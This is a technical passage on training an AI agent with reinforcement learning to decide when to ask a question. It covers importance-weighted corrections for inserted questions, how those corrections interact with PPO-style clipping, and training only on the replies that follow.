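With only two choices, the uncorrected update still has the right sign, so it makes asking rarer when asking is worse. With more choices, it gives the inserted action an unfair early advantage. Suppose the agent inspects the folders' dates in 5% of its own rollouts, and inspecting works slightly better than asking. The inserted questions have nearly three times the weight of the inspections, so asking can become common first. Training may then end before the agent learns to inspect.

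Combining the correction with PPO-style clipping creates another bias. The ratio for an inserted question starts at 0.08, far below the usual lower limit of 0.8. At that ratio, clipping removes the gradient for questions with a negative advantage but keeps it for those with a positive advantage, although the weight makes it small. Training on inserted questions can then make asking more likely when they turn out well, but can't directly make it less likely when they turn out badly.

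For prompted rollouts, the developer also has to score the question's text again without the extra instruction to find its probability under the ordinary prompt. Most of the difference between the two probabilities may come from the few tokens where the model commits to asking. The later words can be almost as likely without the instruction as with it, because they follow from the start of the question.

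A developer could also leave the inserted question out of the update and train only on what follows it. This wouldn't directly teach the agent when to ask, but the agent would practice using the replies. In the earlier two-skill example, an agent that followed 10% of replies needed about 610 units to learn to ask half the time, while one that always followed them needed 108. Practice on inserted questions could close much of that gap before the agent asks often on its own.
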